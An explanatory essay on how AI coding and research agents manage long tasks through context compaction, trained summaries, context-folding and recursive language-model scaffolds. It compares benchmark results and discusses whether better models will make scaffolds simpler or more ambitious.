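OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduced the company's first model trained to work across several context windows through repeated compaction. OpenAI reported that the model worked coherently over millions of tokens and, in internal runs, for more than 24 hours on one task.

The announcement reports that the new model scored 77.9% on SWE-bench Verified, against 73.7% for the previous model, but the new model also ran at a higher reasoning setting. The announcement does not compare the new model with and without compaction.

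METR measured a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes for the model, with an uncertainty range of 75 to 350 minutes. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes, so the result shows steady progress rather than a leap. It doesn't contradict a 24-hour run, because the horizon measures task length in human working time. METR got this figure using its own scaffold. The model seemed to do worse in both Codex, where its estimated horizon was under an hour, and a simple scaffold with automatic compaction. The comparison was preliminary, because the task sets were not identical and METR had spent much longer refining its own scaffold, but it gives no evidence that compaction helped on tasks of this length.

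OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) lists better performance on long tasks through compaction among that model's improvements, and OpenAI later partly credited compaction when GPT-5.3-Codex built complex games over several days. The approach changed with GPT-6 Astra, which has a mode with lasting notes and searchable earlier context windows. OpenAI plans to make this mode the model's default in Codex. With this mode, the scaffold stores more than a chain of summaries would, and the model has more freedom in how to use what is stored.

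### Rewarding a good summary

Engineers usually tell a model in a prompt what a summary should contain. *Training Composer for longer horizons*, by Cassano and Rush, describes how Cursor instead trains its coding model, Composer, to work this out. When the context reaches a fixed number of tokens, the scaffold prompts the model for a summary, and the model continues from that summary. The reward for solving the task applies to everything the model wrote during the attempt, including the summaries. A summary that omits a vital detail tends to lead to failure, so training makes such summaries less likely.

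Cursor compared this training with a carefully tuned prompt, thousands of tokens long, that produced summaries of more than 5,000 tokens. The trained Composer needed little more than "Please summarize the conversation" and wrote summaries of about 1,000 tokens. On Cursor's own benchmark, the training halved the errors that compaction caused. In one task, getting the game Doom to run on a simulated processor, an early version of Composer worked for 170 turns and summarized more than 100,000 tokens in about 1,000. Its summary recorded the fixes so far, a crash it had not yet explained and what to try next.

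Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, measured how much the summaries matter. They kept the working agent the same and changed only the model that summarised for it, which moved its success rate on SWE-bench Verified between 49.0% and 55.5%. They then trained the open model GLM-4.5-Air in several ways and tested each version with compaction and an 80,000-token window:

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
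|---|---|---|
| No further training | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| Reinforcement learning without compaction | 62.5% | 23.6% |
| With compaction, summaries not rewarded | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| With compaction, summaries rewarded | 66.4% | 26.2% |

Rewarding the summaries raised scores by 1.9 points on one benchmark and 4.5 on the other. Scores varied by up to about 3 points between repeated runs, so the 1.9-point gain could be chance, but a smaller model also improved on both benchmarks. Training made these summaries longer and more detailed, while Composer's were much shorter than the ones they replaced, so length alone is a poor guide to quality.

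The new skill partly depended on the scaffold. When the researchers gave the trained model a single 160,000-token window without compaction, it scored 61.8% on SWE-bench Verified, while a model trained for that window scored 64.0%. The scaffold still controlled when compaction happened. It triggered a summary when fewer than 10,240 tokens remained, allowed at most three summaries per task, and normally kept the last two exchanges word for word.

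### Folding away finished work

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, gave the model control over when its context is shortened. Their agent has two extra tools. "Branch" opens a side task, such as searching a large program for one function, and "return" ends it with a short message. The scaffold then removes the side task's steps from the context and keeps only the message.

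A reward for success alone did not teach the agent to do this. It did bulky work in its main thread, or stayed in a branch after finishing the side task. The researchers therefore added one penalty for letting the main thread fill more than half of the context window and another for straying outside a branch's assignment, as judged by a small language model.

Before training, the 36-billion-parameter model did worse with folding than with a long, unmanaged history. Afterwards it did at least as well with a tenth of the window:

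| Set-up | Window | Web research | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, untrained | 327,000 tokens | 47.8% | 55.2% |
| Full history, trained | 327,000 tokens | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| Folding, untrained | 32,000 tokens | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| Folding, trained | 32,000 tokens | 62.0% | 58.0% |

The difference between the two trained agents on SWE-bench Verified is too small to matter. On web research, the folding agent made almost twice as many tool calls, so some of its lead may come from searching more. The evidence that it uses less active context is stronger than the evidence that it performs better.

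### Recursive language models

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a scaffold that keeps most of the input out of the context window, whereas compaction and folding manage text already inside it. The scaffold stores the input as a variable in a programming environment and tells the model only how long it is, how it begins and how to access it. The model writes Python code, and the scaffold runs it and returns a shortened version of what it prints. The code can search the text, cut it into pieces, call a language model on each piece and save the answers in more variables. A two-line loop can make a thousand of these calls, whereas an ordinary agent has to write out every request to a subagent.

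The main model's history still grows, but slowly. If each pass adds at most c tokens and the context window holds K tokens, the model can make about K / c passes. At 2,000 tokens a pass, GPT-5's 272,000-token window allows 136 passes, each of which can start any number of further calls.

One question asked who had won a beauty pageant at the thirteenth edition of a town festival named after a vegetable stew. The input was 1,000 documents with 8.3 million tokens, about 30 times what GPT-5 can read at once. The run went as follows:

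1. GPT-5 wrote code to search the documents for keywords. Some came from the question, such as "beauty pageant". Others were guesses from its general knowledge, including "Dinengdeng Festival", after a Philippine dish.
2. The search turned up a promising article. GPT-5's code passed it to the cheaper GPT-5-mini, which identified the winner as Maria Dalmacio.
3. Two more calls confirmed that the article described the thirteenth festival, in 2017, and removed the winner's middle name.

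The answer was correct and cost 7.9 cents. Having GPT-5-mini read 6 to 11 million tokens would cost an estimated $1.50 to $2.75 if they fitted in its context window.

Keyword searches work less well when the answer depends on every line. In the hardest test, the model had to sort hundreds of questions by type and then list all pairs of users whose questions met some condition. These are the average scores, all with GPT-5 as the main model:

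| Task | Input tokens | GPT-5 alone | Compaction | OpenCode, input in a file | Recursive model | Its cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about code | 23,000–4.2 million | 24% | 58% | 64% | 62% | $0.11 |
| Research in documents | 6–11 million | 0% | 70.5% | 94% | 91.3% | $0.99 |
| Counting by type | 131,000 | 44% | 46% | 52% | 56% | $0.43 |
| Listing pairs | 32,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 4.8% | 58% | $0.33 |

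On the first two tasks, an ordinary coding agent did slightly better once it had the input in a file, so keeping the text outside the window seems to account for most of the benefit there. On the pairs task, calling models from code produced the benefit, even though the input fitted easily into GPT-5's window. The comparison with compaction is somewhat unfair, because the much weaker GPT-5-nano wrote the summaries.

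A model can also use the environment badly. In one run on the pairs task, which cost $1.12, Qwen3-Coder used model calls to sort the questions in batches of 100, found 131 matching users and used code to list all 8,515 pairs. It then repeated the work five times, ignored the stored list and wrote out a wrong answer. Training can reduce such mistakes. After training on 1,000 examples of another model's runs on unrelated tasks, the small model Qwen3-8B improved by a median of 28% and worked more than three times as fast.

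A small replication found that the method can also worsen performance. In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) tested two open models on 20 questions per condition, asking each question once. On the counting task, the scaffold raised DeepSeek v3.2's accuracy from 0% to 42.1% but lowered Kimi K2's from 86.6% to 60%. DeepSeek's 0% is misleading because the model had found answers but given them in the wrong format. On simple retrieval, both models scored 100% without the scaffold and lower with it. When the called models could make recursive calls of their own, DeepSeek's average retrieval time rose from 3.6 seconds without the scaffold to 344.5 seconds, and its accuracy fell to 70%.

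### Learning in the weights

All these methods store what the agent learns as text or variables, and the network's weights stay fixed while the agent works. An agent could instead update its weights as it works, which would store lasting memory in the network itself.

Some systems already do this on small problems. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on an abstract-puzzle competition, describes "refinement loops" that use a feedback signal to improve the solution to one puzzle at a time. Most revise a program or a commercial model's answer. A few adjust a network's weights, and some networks with only 7 million parameters and no earlier training were competitive.

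That is far from a large model that remembers a month of correspondence. Even these loops need software to calculate the feedback, change the weights and save the result. Memory in weights would also be harder to manage than memory in files. Summer Yue could have opened AGENTS.md to see whether her instruction was there, but nobody can check a network's weights for an instruction that way.

### Storage, repetition, action and checking

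The argument for scaffolds is that long tasks need four things that a single call to a model seems to lack. Training affects each of them differently.

Once the work outgrows the context window, storage has to be outside the network. Training can teach a model what to save and when to look it up, as it did with Composer, but fixed weights can't store the file or log itself. The theoretical model in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) also needs outside storage. Its output can pause the current context and start a new one for a subproblem, but the network only writes the call. A procedure around the network has to recognise the call and keep the paused text.

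The scaffold is less clearly needed for repetition. Even a "single call" to a language model contains a loop, because the serving software adds each new token to the input and runs the network again. Reasoning models use this loop to take many steps before they answer. Training can therefore replace a hand-written sequence of prompts and teach a model when to stop, but a purchasing agent still needs outside software to restart it when parts arrive three weeks later.

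Even a perfect model needs a system outside it to carry out its actions, and training can improve only which actions the model chooses. Tasks that end in text, such as a translation or a written proof, may need no action.

Researchers have argued most about checking plans. In 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that language models alone can neither plan nor verify plans. They noted that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans on standard test problems could be carried out and reached the goal. In their LLM-Modulo design, the model proposes a plan, reliable outside programs test and criticize it, and the model revises it until it passes.

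Reasoning models soon undermined the first half of this argument. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), from the same group, reported that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the group's standard block-stacking problems without an outside verifier, but only 52.8% when the same problems were disguised with unfamiliar names.

The second half has held up better. A model may produce a correct plan without a verifier, but the user still needs some reason to trust the plan. A second call to the same model provides a weaker reason than a proof checker, since both calls can make the same mistake. A model also cannot check some facts by reasoning alone, such as whether a program runs or an email still exists.

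Outside verifiers are also used during training. Sun and colleagues used unit tests to reward the coding agent, and Li and colleagues rewarded correct solutions. A model trained this way learns from many checked attempts and can still benefit from them when no checker is available. This makes errors rarer but doesn't show which answers contain them.

Checks during a task can still help. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on problems made of many dependent parts. It solved 38.7% alone, 50.6% with a recursive scaffold, and 65.6% when the scaffold included instructions on how to divide a problem and check each partial answer before using it. The study did not measure the effects of checking and better division separately. In mathematics, the scaffold without these instructions reduced the score from 26% to 5.6%, so access to code and further model calls helped only when the model used them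 well.

### Simpler scaffolds or more ambitious ones

Some developers expect general training to make hand-built scaffolds obsolete. Two results support this view. Composer's one-line summary prompt outperformed thousands of tokens of careful instructions, and Kimi K2 answered better without the recursive scaffold. Anthropic expects its current agent loop to become outdated, as the context resets did, and designed Managed Agents so that engineers can replace the loop.

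Better models also make new kinds of scaffold worthwhile. Anthropic's earlier models could not keep track of several working environments, but newer ones can, so Managed Agents now lets one agent work in many. When Zhang and colleagues allowed three levels of recursive calls instead of one, GPT-5's score on the pairs task rose from 58% to 76%, while the weaker Qwen3-Coder's fell from 23.1% to 21.1%. Qwen3-Coder's score on the counting task also fell, from 48% to 32%, because it made more coding errors and each level added to them.

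Results on the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 support both views. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-5.5 a score of 0.43%. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the simpler scaffold, and most of that rise probably came from the model. The scaffold that preserved Astra's reasoning and compacted its history raised its score to 99.9% and cut the cost of the test from $26,000 to $19,000, according to ARC Prize. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two features had already tripled the score of the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol. Both features let the model continue from its own earlier work without giving it any advice about solving puzzles.
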